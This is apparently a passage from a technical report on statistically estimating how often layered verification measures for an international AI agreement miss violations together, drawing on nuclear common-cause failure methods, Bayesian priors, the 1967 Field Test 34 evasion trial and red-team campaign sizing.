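Some joint misses are chance overlap, which would occur even if the layers were independent. If layer A misses with probability a and layer B independently misses with probability b, both miss with probability ab. At least one misses with probability a + b − ab, since adding a and b counts the joint misses twice. The share of miss events that are joint misses is then

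ab / (a + b − ab)

If both layers have the same miss probability p, this simplifies to p / (2 − p). Two independent layers that each miss 10% of violations produce joint misses in 5.3% of miss events. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the figure is about 0.05%. At 50%, it is one third, the same α₂ as in the dependent case from the first section, where each layer missed only 10%.

New verification layers may well miss often when a skilled team attacks them, so analysts have to separate chance overlap from common causes. Suppose that a common cause is present with probability c and always makes both layers miss. When it is absent, the layers miss independently with probabilities a and b. Then

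P(joint) = c + (1 − c)ab

A campaign does not observe a, b or c directly, but they can be worked out from the detections. Layer A detects a violation only if the common cause is absent and A does not miss for its own reasons, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − a). For layer B the probability is (1 − c)(1 − b), and for both layers together it is (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying the two single-layer probabilities and dividing by the joint one leaves 1 − c, so

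c = 1 − P(A detects) × P(B detects) / P(both detect)

In the dependent case, each layer detects 90% of violations and both detect 85%. This gives c = 1 − 0.81/0.85 ≈ 0.047 and a = b = 1 − 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.056, which match the values in the first section's example. The formula's denominator comes from the trials in which both layers detect the violation. The alpha factors leave these trials out.

A good fit does not prove a common cause. Two layers provide three independent frequencies and the model has three unknowns, so it can reproduce any record in which joint misses are at least as common as they would be if the layers missed violations independently. Suppose instead that one violation in five is hard to detect, each layer independently misses half of the hard ones, and neither misses an easy one. Each layer still misses 10% of violations and both still miss the same 5%, but no single condition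 defeats both layers outright.

The two explanations require different repairs. If the Verifier improves layer B until it misses only 10% of the hard cases, the joint miss rate falls from 5% to 1%. If a common cause is present in 4.7% of violations, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 4.7% until the Verifier removes that cause. The Verifier cannot tell from the counts which explanation is right, but might be able to tell from the red team's log of how each attempt worked.

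When joint misses are rarer than chance would predict, the formula gives a negative c, and the analyst should drop the model and report the pattern estimates. With three layers, each pair may have its own common cause, and another cause may defeat all three. These four causes and the three individual miss probabilities make seven unknowns, as many as in estimating the pattern probabilities directly. The model therefore reduces the number of unknowns only if the analyst can rule out some of the causes beforehand.

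### Scoring ambiguous results

Some trials will end in neither a clear miss nor a clear detection. Nuclear analysts have a similar problem with worn or partly working equipment. Since 1988, NRC guidance has handled such cases with impact vectors, as Ma and colleagues recount in their history of the method. An impact vector lists the probabilities that an event amounted to no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

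Suppose one pump fails and the other is so worn that an analyst gives it a 50% chance of failing when needed. The vector is then 0 for no failures, 0.5 for one failure and 0.5 for two. Adding the vectors of all events gives the counts used in the estimate, so a database can contain fractions of an event.

Doubt about the timing or the shared cause also changes the vector. If the analyst is 80% sure that the two pumps share a cause, the event contributes 0.4 of a double failure, which is 80% of 0.5. It also contributes 0.7 of a single failure, with 0.4 from the possibility that the cause was shared and 0.3 from the possibility that the pumps had unrelated problems and should count as two events.

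An evasion campaign should adapt this method by applying the fractions to outcome patterns, so that the record still shows which layer's result was in doubt. It should also record a joint miss as one joint miss, not two separate misses, even when it is unclear whether the layers failed from a shared cause, because the violation got past both layers either way. The decomposition into c, a and b accounts for the cause later.

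Suppose, for example, that layer A misses a staged training run and layer B raises an alarm two days after the run ends. The staged run was short, but a real one would last for months, and the organisers judge that the alarm would then have a 70% chance of coming in time. The trial counts as 0.7 of a miss by A alone and 0.3 of a joint miss.

An alarm for the wrong reason is harder to score. A layer might flag the right data centre for suspected chip smuggling when the actual violation was a hidden training run. The score should depend on whether the follow-up inspection would have exposed the training run, and assessors can best find out by carrying out that inspection as part of the exercise. Where that is too expensive, they have to estimate the probability. They should also check how often the layer raises the same alarm during honest work. If it does so routinely, the alarm was probably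 a coincidence and the result is close to a miss.

Assessors should score each trial as a whole instead of scoring the layers separately and multiplying, because a careless scoring rule could create or hide the dependence that the campaign is meant to measure. Suppose both layers raise late alarms, and each alarm has a 50% chance of being early enough. Multiplying assigns a quarter of the trial to each of the four combinations of detection and miss. But if the only uncertainty in both cases is how long a real training run would last, then either both alarms are in time or neither is. The trial should then count as half a detection by both layers and half a joint miss, which is twice the joint miss count that multiplying gives.

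When a campaign has few trials, scoring decisions can affect the result as much as the data. If three of forty trials are clear joint misses and two are doubtful, the observed joint miss rate is 7.5% or 12.5%, depending on whether assessors count the doubtful trials as joint misses. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the rate depends on judgement.

### What Field Test 34 recorded

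In 1967, the US government ran a large evasion trial, Field Test 34, to examine whether inspectors could verify the destruction of nuclear weapons and how many design secrets they would learn in the process. The trial was the culmination of a joint programme by the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of declassified records.

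The summary volume of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a test at four weapons plants that lasted from June to October. Twenty-six inspectors, almost all of them serving military officers, worked in teams of two or four to examine 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. They had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake.

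The organisers built four types of fake. They expected three to fail inspection at successively higher levels of access and the fourth to pass at every level.

| Access to the weapon | Real weapons called fake | Fakes called fake | Fakes the organisers expected inspectors to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior only | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| Plus open access doors and Geiger counters | 10% | 40% | 25% |
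| Plus photographs and better radiation instruments | 8% | 53% | 50% |
| Plus X-ray images | 5% | 62% | 75% |

Inspectors with access only to the exterior flagged real weapons as fake five times as often as they flagged actual fakes. The agency concluded that many calls at this level of access were mostly guesses. If the organisers had presented only fakes, the 3% alarm rate on fakes would have looked like a small ability to detect them.

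The teams made 720 calls on weapons, and 478 were correct. The calls were far from independent, because the four batches of weapons were identical and contained only nine designs, so each design received an average of 80 calls. Inspectors also became familiar with the designs. One group's average time per weapon fell from 26 minutes on its first batch to 16 on its second, and teams with X-ray images stopped filling in the full data forms for designs they recognised. Under the counting rule above, the 32 fakes count as four routes.

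Each access level included everything that inspectors could do at the level below, so the levels only slightly resemble layers. A fake that passed with X-rays had also passed a visual inspection by the same team. Comparing the levels shows how much more inspectors catch with better access, but it shows little about how often separate checks fail together.

Inspectors also checked the uranium and plutonium that the plants recovered from the weapons. Plant staff controlled the laboratories and secretly falsified 187 of the 504 operations on samples. The inspectors detected seven. A detection counted only if the team identified a falsified sample and correctly explained how the staff had falsified it, a stricter rule than most verification agreements would need.

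Most of the seven detections came from faults in the evasion. One team made three of them when an instrument the staff had altered malfunctioned. Once the staff repaired it, the same evasion succeeded again. Another detection followed a technician's careless remark in front of inspectors. If the three detections from the malfunction are counted as one, there were at most five.

The malfunction also shows that a layer-by-layer record is incomplete. The altered instrument's reading did not match what the inspectors could see during a different analysis of the same samples. Neither analysis alone revealed the evasion, but the disagreement between them did. A campaign's record should have a separate entry for such detections.

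Part of the laboratory work comes close to providing joint outcomes. In a special exercise with uranium, each sample went through three analyses, and the staff planned to falsify all three for half of the samples. The agency's totals imply that nine teams, including one of professional scientists, handled 36 falsified samples, and that all three analyses missed the falsification in 32 of them (89%). The individual analyses missed about 96% of the time. Three independent analyses with that miss rate would all miss 89% of the time, which matches the result.

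These results do not show that the analyses were independent, and the same staff controlled all the equipment, which is an obvious common cause. When each of three checks misses 96% of the time, all three miss together 89% of the time if they are independent and 96% of the time if they always fail together. Over 36 samples, that is a difference of fewer than three joint misses. A campaign can reveal dependence only if the layers catch a fair share of the violations. The three analyses were also parts of one inspection system, and none of them could have checked compliance from end to end.

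A third check compared the weight of the weapons that went in with the weight of the material that came out. For one batch, three teams found between 68 and 78 pounds missing, while a fourth found 591 pounds too much. The largest discrepancy was 800 pounds, nearly as much as all the fissile material recovered from a batch. The summary volume gives no threshold for treating a discrepancy as an alarm, so nobody can now score these results as misses or detections.

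The most useful comparison would be between the weapon inspections and the laboratory analyses, which relied on quite different evidence. The summary volume reports the two separately. Aftergood, in *Once Upon a Time the US Led the World*, puts the full documentation at more than a thousand pages, so the results for each team may survive in the annexes. Even those results could not show how the outcomes of the two checks were related, because the fake weapons and the falsified samples were separate evasions. The samples came from the material of a whole batch, and there was no single violation that both checks could have detected.

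## Choosing a prior for layers with no failure record

The NRC bases its priors on decades of equipment failure data. Verification layers have no comparable record, so an analyst must either borrow a prior from another field or build one from judgement.

### Borrowing the nuclear prior

The operator of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors has investigated whether to use the generic prior that the NRC publishes for cases where no reasonable data exist. The reactors contain many components that the US and international databases do not cover, and the fleet is too small to supply much data of its own. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that using the fleet's records alone gives an estimate of zero for the fraction of failures involving three or more components.

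Extrapolating from American reactors to verification layers is a much bigger step than extrapolating to British reactors. Pumps fail because they wear out or clog, whereas a red team studies a pair of layers to find one fault that disables both, which suggests that the nuclear figure is too low. But verification layers differ from each other far more than the pumps in a group do, which suggests that it is too high. There are no data on which effect is larger. Zhang and colleagues compared strainers with generators and found that the figure transfers poorly even among machines.

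The nuclear figure can also be lower than chance overlap alone would produce. If two independent layers each miss 10% of violations, both miss in 5.3% of the cases where at least one does. The generic prior has a mean of 2.05%, and an analyst who used it for two layers with 10% miss rates would start out about 89% sure that they miss together less often than independent layers would. A mean of 2.05% matches independent layers only if each misses about 4% of violations.

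The nuclear prior may not be a safe pessimistic starting point, even if diverse layers do at least as well as identical pumps, because a prior that looks pessimistic can give an optimistic answer after testing. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, found that this happens when assessors use an old system's distribution as the prior for its replacement, even if the replacement is certain to be better.

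For example, suppose the old system fails on either 1% or 50% of demands, with equal probability. The new system fails on 1% in the first case and 5% in the second, so it is never worse. Twenty tests of the new system without a failure practically rule out a rate of 50%, so an analyst who borrowed the old system's distribution would estimate 1%. But they do not rule out 5%, and the correct estimate for the new system is 2.2%.

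Littlewood and colleagues also calculate how much an old system's record is worth before testing starts. If the old system has a known failure probability p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the highest possible mean for the new system is

cp + (1 − c)

The same reasoning works for alpha factors. If an analyst is 90% sure that α₂ for two layers is no higher than the nuclear average of 2.05%, the highest possible mean for α₂ is 11.8%. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that the analyst is wrong, in which case every miss event could be a joint miss.

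Another option is to base the prior on a score of the layers' design. Britain's nuclear industry uses the Unified Partial Method, which rates a system in eight categories, such as diversity and separation, and converts the scores into an estimate of the fraction of failures that have a common cause. Experts could similarly rate verification layers for shared suppliers, inspectors and data sources. But the weights in the nuclear method came from an analysis of electrical systems and discussions with engineers, and Rowlands and El-Shanawany cite a comparison in which the method gave significantly higher common-cause probabilities than plant data did. Nobody has the data to set or check such weights for verification layers.

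### One record under several priors

An example from the nuclear literature shows how much the prior can matter. Dana Kelly and Corwin Atwood considered a group of four components with 36 failure events, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly compare the estimates this record gives under different priors in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (2013).

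Kelly and Atwood's own prior has means of 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% for failures of one, two, three and four components, and a weight of 10 events. The uniform prior adds one imaginary event to each of the four outcomes. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, adds half an event to each.

| Prior | Weight | One fails | Two fail | Three fail | Four fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed fractions) | 0 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
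| Kelly and Atwood | 10 | 96.7% | 2.8% | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Same means, lower weight | 2 | 97.1% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 93.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Uniform | 4 | 90.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The Jeffreys row corrects an error in the paper by Troffaes and colleagues. They print a weight of 4 and a denominator of 40, which makes their four estimates add up to 95%. Four parameters of 0.5 add up to a weight of 2, so the denominator should be 38.

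The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest for double failures, which happened once, but almost a hundred times the lowest for failures of all four components, which never happened. When an outcome has not occurred, its estimate is the prior mean multiplied by s/(N + s), so all the information about its size comes from the prior. Estimates of joint misses in a verification campaign are likely to depend on the prior in the same way.

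The uniform prior implies that 75% of failure events in a group of four components involve more than one component, so it is not neutral. The share it assigns to joint failures also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. For two verification layers, joint misses make up half of all miss events under a uniform prior on the alpha factors, but a third under a uniform prior on the four outcome patterns, because three of those patterns include a miss and only one is a joint miss.

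Setting a separate prior for each alpha factor can also produce estimates that add up to more than 100%. Rowlands and El-Shanawany tried this with an invented record of 14 failures, in which 11 involved one component, two involved two, one involved three and none involved four. The resulting means were 75%, 19%, 12.5% and 6%, which add up to more than 112%. They had not expected so large an excess. It arises because a uniform prior on a single fraction has a mean of 50%, so the means of four such priors add up to 200% before any data are included. A joint Dirichlet prior avoids the problem.

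### Using a range of priors

An analyst who cannot justify a single prior can use a set of them. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley developed and Troffaes and colleagues adapted to alpha factors, each prior mean tⱼ and the prior weight s have lower and upper limits. The analyst applies the usual updating formula to every combination within those limits and reports the lowest and highest results.

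Few experts could say how many events their opinion is worth, so Troffaes and colleagues suggest asking how many single failures in a row would make the expert halve the upper estimate for multiple failures. With a prior weight of s, an upper estimate of t falls to st/(m + s) after m single failures, which is half of t when m equals s. The expert's answer is therefore the upper limit on the prior weight. To find the lower limit, the analyst asks how many multiple failures in a row would make the expert halve the lower estimate for single failures.

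Troffaes and colleagues think 10 and 1 are reasonable answers for the 36-event example, because a run of multiple failures should change an expert's mind quickly. With Kelly and Atwood's means, these limits give an estimate of between 0.014% and 0.11% for failures of all four components. This wide range shows that the record contains little information about such failures.

Their second example has invented but realistic numbers. Two identical power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only when both lines fail. National statistics suggest that between 10% and 20% of failure events are double failures, and the prior weight is between 1 and 4 events. Over 12 years, the lines had 11 failure events, three of them double. The lowest estimate of α₂ combines the lower prior mean with the higher weight, and the highest estimate combines the upper prior mean with the lower weight:

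lowest: (3 + 4 × 0.1) / (11 + 4) = 22.7%

highest: (3 + 1 × 0.2) / (11 + 1) = 26.7%

Troffaes and colleagues then estimate how often customers lose power. The lines failed 14 times in 24 line-years, counting each double failure once for each line. Combining this record with national figures gives a failure rate for each line of between 0.54 and 0.58 a year. When one line fails, the probability that the other fails with it is between 36% and 41%. Multiplying the two ranges, with a small allowance for approximation, gives between 0.19 and 0.24 double failures a year.

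The observed share of double failures, 27%, is above the whole range that the national statistics suggested. This conflict widens the estimate, whose limits are 4.0 percentage points apart. If only two of the 11 events had been double failures, the observed share would have been within the prior range, and the estimate would have run from 16.0% to 18.7%, a gap of 2.7 points. With a single Dirichlet prior, the analyst would get a weighted average in both cases and would not see from it whether the data conflicted with the prior.

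### Starting from partial beliefs

The imprecise Dirichlet model still requires every prior in the set to be a Dirichlet distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference drops that requirement. The assessor states only a few beliefs that are easy to defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst estimate after the tests.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, apply the method to a protection system with two different software channels. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, just as a pair of layers fails only if both miss the violation. Engineers on a real system of this kind had claimed failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels, and multiplied them to get 1 in a million for the system. They thought the channel figures were pessimistic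 enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had measured the pessimism or the dependence.

Their method takes the two channels' failure probabilities, a and b, as known. The assessor adds one belief, the doubt d, defined as the probability that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would. The assessor therefore assigns probability 1 − d to joint failure rates of ab or less, and d to rates between ab and the smaller of a and b, because the channels cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails.

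Many priors fit this description. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that no prior gives a worse result than one with all its probability at just two points. The lower point should be at ab, the top of its range, since moving it up always raises the estimate. The upper point, z, depends on the tests. Before any tests, the worst choice is the smaller of a and b. After N tests without a joint failure, so high a rate may no longer be the worst choice, because a system that bad would probably have failed by then. The worst z is then the value that maximises

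[(1 − d) ab (1 − ab)^N + d z (1 − z)^N] / [(1 − d)(1 − ab)^N + d (1 − z)^N]

This expression is the posterior mean, and its maximum is the conservative estimate. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, a doubt of 10% gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 before testing. After 2,000 tests without a joint failure, the estimate falls to about 1 in 48,000.

A small change in doubt can greatly change the amount of testing required. Suppose one channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, and the engineers want to claim a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that an assessor with 10% doubt would need 43,667 tests without a joint failure, while one with 1% doubt would need 1,055.

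New verification layers will probably miss violations far more often than reactor software fails, so the table applies the same formula to two layers that each miss 10% of violations. It shows the conservative estimate of their joint miss rate. If the layers were independent, the joint miss rate would be 1%.

| Doubt | Before any trials | After 20 trials without a joint miss | After 40 | After 100 |
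|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Even a few dozen trials reduce these estimates a good deal, partly because the method assumes the individual miss rates are known exactly, when in practice analysts would have to estimate those too. No number of trials can bring the estimate below 1%, because the worst prior always has its lower point at 1%.

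There is little evidence for deciding how much to doubt independence. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. Statistical tests on 162 pairs of versions found that 23 pairs, or 14%, did significantly worse than independent programs would. Littlewood and Povyakalo use that 14% as an estimate of doubt. This favors independence, because the tests could have missed dependence in some of the other 139 pairs. They also note that the programs were not comparable to real safety software, and that they knew of no published data on separate channel failures in working systems.

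Assessors can instead start from the belief that one channel might be perfect. If channel A fails with probability a, and channel B has a probability q of being imperfect, the pair fails with probability at most aq. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops this approach, and *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends it to channels that are only nearly perfect. The approach suits devices simple enough to have no faults. Few people would believe that no state could evade a verification layer, so it seems better to ask assessors how much they doubt that the layers are independent.

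Littlewood and Povyakalo's estimate uses only the joint results, so it discards information about failures of a single layer. Twenty trials in which both layers detect every violation count the same as twenty in which each layer misses ten violations that the other catches, although the second record is much stronger evidence that the layers have different weaknesses. But including single-layer failures is not straightforward. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, included them for the case where one channel may be perfect, and found that the estimates were no longer guaranteed to be conservative once failures had occurred. In one case, failures of the other channel led to the absurd conclusion that the system was certainly perfect.

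The method also assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that without this assumption, a long run of successes can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in a system that cannot be perfect, because the run looks more and more like one result repeated many times. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives conditions under which the conservative answer is close to the usual one. In an evasion campaign, counting repeated attempts on one route as a single trial reduces the risk.

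Prior beliefs that are too weak can make the conservative answer useless. In one example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst-case probability that a program will handle its future demands correctly is zero, even though it handled most past demands correctly.

### When the results conflict with the prior

Suppose a campaign against two layers produces 20 miss events. The table shows what four analysts would conclude about α₂, the share of miss events that are joint misses, both if none of the 20 were joint and if five were. The fourth analyst is a sceptic whose prior has a mean of 30% and a weight of 10 events.

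| Prior | Weight | Mean before the campaign | Mean after no joint misses | 95% sure that α₂ is below | Mean after five joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC generic | 23 | 2.05% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 13% |
| Jeffreys | 1 | 50% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 26% |
| Uniform | 2 | 50% | 4.5% | 13% | 27% |
| Sceptical | 10 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

(The 95% limits apply to the campaign with no joint misses.)

With no joint misses on record, the sceptic's estimate is nine times the estimate from the NRC prior. The Jeffreys and uniform priors started with higher means than the sceptic's but end up lower, because they carry so little weight relative to the data. The record is also limited evidence that the layers are good, because if two independent layers each miss 10% of violations, about a third of campaigns with 20 miss events would contain no joint miss. But all four analysts can reject the dependent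 case from the first section, in which a third of miss events were joint misses.

After five joint misses, three of the analysts have nearly the same estimate, and the analyst who borrowed the NRC prior has a much lower one. That estimate, 13%, is a compromise between a prior mean of 2% and an observed share of 25%, and neither the nuclear data nor the campaign supports it.

An analyst can detect such conflicts by calculating how probable the result was under the prior. Under the NRC prior, the probability of five or more joint misses in 20 miss events is about 0.5%. Under the sceptical prior, the probability of no joint misses is 2.3%, which is a milder conflict. After a surprising result, the analyst should re-examine the prior before publishing an average of the two, although the result does not prove that the prior was wrong.

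The same calculation can compare priors with each other. Suppose a mediator considers the NRC prior and the sceptical prior equally plausible. If none of twenty miss events is a joint miss, that result is about 32 times as probable under the NRC prior, so the mediator should favour that prior by about 32 to 1. If exactly five are joint misses, the mediator should favour the sceptical prior by about 36 to 1. The mediator's combined estimate would be 1.4% in the first case and 26% in the second. Giving weight to both priors therefore lets the mediator shift quickly from one to the other, which an analyst committed to a single prior cannot do.

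### What parties with different priors could agree on

The parties to an AI agreement may disagree about the prior for reasons that no statistical method can remove. A state that wants fewer inspections has an incentive to claim that the layers are nearly independent, and a suspicious rival has an incentive to claim the opposite. The Prover may also know things the Verifier does not, such as whether its own chips contain a backdoor. The Verifier therefore has no good reason to average its prior with the Prover's, although it might learn something from the Prover's reasons.

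A standard recipe for the prior would also favor one side. The NRC's recipe sets the prior weight at roughly 0.5 divided by the prior mean, so a party that expects 2% of miss events to be joint misses gets a weight of about 25 events, while one that expects 30% gets less than 2. After 20 miss events without a joint miss, the second party's estimate would fall from 30% to 2.3%. Because the recipe lowers pessimists' estimates much faster than optimists', a pessimistic party would be unwise to accept it.

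The parties could more easily agree on a procedure. Before the campaign, each would deposit its prior with a neutral body and state how many miss events without a joint miss would make it halve its highest estimate, which is the question Troffaes and colleagues propose. The sceptic in the table would answer ten. A party that answered 1,000 would admit that no affordable exercise could change its mind, and the others could then decide whether to hold the exercise. The parties would also agree beforehand on how to score the trials, so that they would all update on the same record.

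They could then avoid having to settle whose prior is right by agreeing, for example, to reduce inspections only if the highest estimate from any party's prior is below a set limit. With no joint misses in 20 miss events, all four estimates in the table meet a limit of 15%, so the choice of prior would not matter. With a limit of 5%, the sceptic would object and the parties would need more trials. This rule lets the most pessimistic party block a decision, but a party to a treaty can usually do that anyway by refusing to sign.

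Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest also using their method to challenge the other side's claims. Suppose the Prover claims that two layers, each of which misses 10% of violations, jointly miss no more than 2%. Their formula gives the largest doubt compatible with this claim, where doubt is the probability that the layers are worse than independent. It is 11% before any trials, 41% after 20 trials without a joint miss, and 63% after 40. After 20 clean trials, the Verifier could accept the claim if its doubt was below 41%. The two sides might still disagree about that probability, but they could argue from evidence both can examine, such as who made the sensors and who inspects the chips.

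## How many trials would change the estimate

The number of trials needed depends on what the parties want to learn. Showing that two layers have a joint miss rate below 1% takes about 300 trials, even if no attempt evades both layers. Telling independent layers from strongly dependent ones can take fewer than 100. If the parties want to choose between two options, such as whether or not to add inspections, the best number depends on how bad each wrong choice would be.

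The calculations assume that the trials are independent of each other and that each has the same probability of a joint miss. This is hard to defend when one team makes many attempts, so a later subsection corrects for it.

### Setting an upper limit on the joint miss rate

If the true joint miss rate is p, a single trial passes without a joint miss with probability 1 − p, and n trials all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A campaign with no joint misses therefore rules out a rate of p or more, with 95% confidence, once that probability has fallen to 5%:

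(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the campaign needs 299 trials. The confidence level describes the procedure. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at most one campaign in twenty would complete 299 trials without a joint miss.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. If none of n patients has had a particular complication, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

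One joint miss raises the requirement by more than half.

| Upper limit to demonstrate | Trials needed with no joint miss | Trials needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The last row applies to a stack of three layers. If each layer misses 10% of violations independently of the others, their joint miss rate is 0.1%, and a campaign would need about 3,000 trials to confirm that the rate is no higher. Field Test 34 took months to produce 720 calls on weapons, so that many trials looks unrealistic unless the red team can automate its attempts.

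The table also understates the difficulty because it omits the chance that a campaign will produce no joint misses. If two layers are independent and their joint miss rate is exactly 1%, a 299-trial campaign has only a 5% chance of producing none. For an 80% chance, the true joint miss rate would have to be about 0.075%, which two equally good independent layers reach only if each misses 2.7% of violations.

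Organisers should therefore aim for a limit well above the rate they expect. For a pair with a true rate of 1%, they could try to show that the rate is below 5%. A plan that allows no joint misses in 59 trials would succeed 55% of the time. Allowing one joint miss in 93 trials raises the chance to 76%, and allowing two in 124 raises it to 87%.

This limit is appealing partly because, unlike a Bayesian limit, it needs no prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters when the event has never been observed. In its example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none had a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, and a uniform prior gives almost the same figure. But other symmetric priors, also meant to express ignorance, can bring the limit arbitrarily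 close to zero. A prior centred on the old agent's known risk of 0.15%, weighted as if it came from 28 patients, gives a limit of 0.11%.

The number of trials needed to bound the joint miss rate depends on the analyst's prior. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, an analyst with a uniform prior needs 298 trials without a joint miss, while one with the Jeffreys prior needs about 190, even though both priors are meant to be neutral.

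### Telling dependence from independence

A campaign can be much smaller if it only has to distinguish between two stated hypotheses. The usual measure of the evidence is the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against the other. *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors* (Pawel and Held, 2024) explains that when each hypothesis gives an exact probability for every outcome, the Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. By convention, a factor of 3 is substantial evidence, a factor of 10 is strong, and anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

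In the running example, each layer misses 10% of violations, and the joint miss rate is 1% if the layers are independent and 5% if they are dependent. A trial without a joint miss has a probability of 99% under independence and 95% under dependence, so it favours independence by a factor of 1.042. It takes 56 such trials in a row to reach a factor of 10. A single joint miss favours dependence by a factor of 5, and offsetting it takes about 39 further trials without one.

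This calculation ignores which layer missed when only one did. The full record has four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if dependent | What one such trial favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 1% | 5% | Dependence, by 5 |
| Only A misses | 9% | 5% | Independence, by 1.8 |
| Only B misses | 9% | 5% | Independence, by 1.8 |
| Both detect | 81% | 85% | Dependence, by 1.05 |

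Most of the evidence for independence comes from violations that one layer missed and the other caught. To find how fast it builds up, the analyst averages the logarithms of the factors, since the factors multiply. If the layers are independent, the average per trial is

0.01 × ln(1/5) + 0.18 × ln 1.8 + 0.81 × ln(0.81/0.85) ≈ 0.051

With the full record, the evidence reaches a factor of 10 (ln 10, or 2.30) after about 45 trials on average. With joint misses alone, it takes about 93 trials on average, more than the run of 56 because a joint miss can interrupt that run. If the layers are dependent, it takes about 37 trials to get strong evidence of dependence with the full record and 56 with joint misses alone.

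The figure of 45 trials is an average, and a campaign fixed at that length on independent layers would reach a factor of 10 a little less than half the time. For a chance of about 80%, the organisers would need roughly 100 trials.

The full record is more informative because the calculation treats the 10% miss rates as known. Suppose both layers detected every violation in 56 trials. Joint misses alone would favour independence by a factor of 10, while the full record would favour dependence by a factor of about 15. Neither result would be reliable, because such a record is extremely improbable under both hypotheses. It would be more reasonable to conclude that the layers miss far fewer than 10% of these violations.

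An analyst can avoid relying on layer A's miss rate by looking only at the violations that A missed. Layer B would miss 10% of these if the layers are independent and 50% if they are dependent, so each one that B catches favours independence by a factor of 1.8 (0.9/0.5). If B catches all four of four such violations, the combined factor is 10.5. The probability of that result is 66% if the layers are independent and 6% if they are dependent.

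Collecting four misses by A takes about 40 trials if A misses 10% of violations, but about 400 if it misses 1%. The organisers could avoid those trials by assuming that A has been evaded and testing only B, though this assumption can bias the estimate.

#### The risk of a wrong verdict

Strong evidence sometimes favors the wrong hypothesis. For a fixed number of trials, the probability of such misleading evidence with strength k is at most 1/k, according to *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017). In the running example, a dependent pair would have no joint misses in 56 trials 5.7% of the time, which is below the 10% limit. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) cites a stronger result by Herbert Robbins, that the same limit holds even if an analyst checks the ratio after every observation.

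Checking the results as trials come in can save money. For example, two joint misses in the first 24 trials favour dependence by a factor of 10. But the campaign still needs a maximum length. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that without one, an experiment that is too weak may run indefinitely, at a cost nobody can limit beforehand. If the maximum is too low, only lucky runs reach the threshold, and those runs exaggerate the effect most. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) judges such plans by the expected number of observations, how much that number varies and the probability of reaching conclusive evidence. Red-team organisers could calculate all three before hiring anyone.

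The more serious danger is that neither hypothesis is true. Suppose the true joint miss rate is 2%, twice what independent layers would produce. In the running example, that is closer to the independent case than to the dependent one, so the full record of about 100 trials would, on average, give strong evidence for independence. At a true rate of about 2.8%, the evidence would, on average, favor neither hypothesis, however long the campaign lasted.

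Pawel and Held handle this uncertainty by using one prior to plan the study and another to analyse it. The planning prior describes what the organisers believe about the true value, including the possibility that it lies between the two hypotheses. In one of Pawel and Held's examples, adding observations can bring the chance of compelling evidence arbitrarily close to 100% if the study is planned around a single assumed value, but the chance never exceeds 77.3% if the planning prior allows a spread of values around the same centre.

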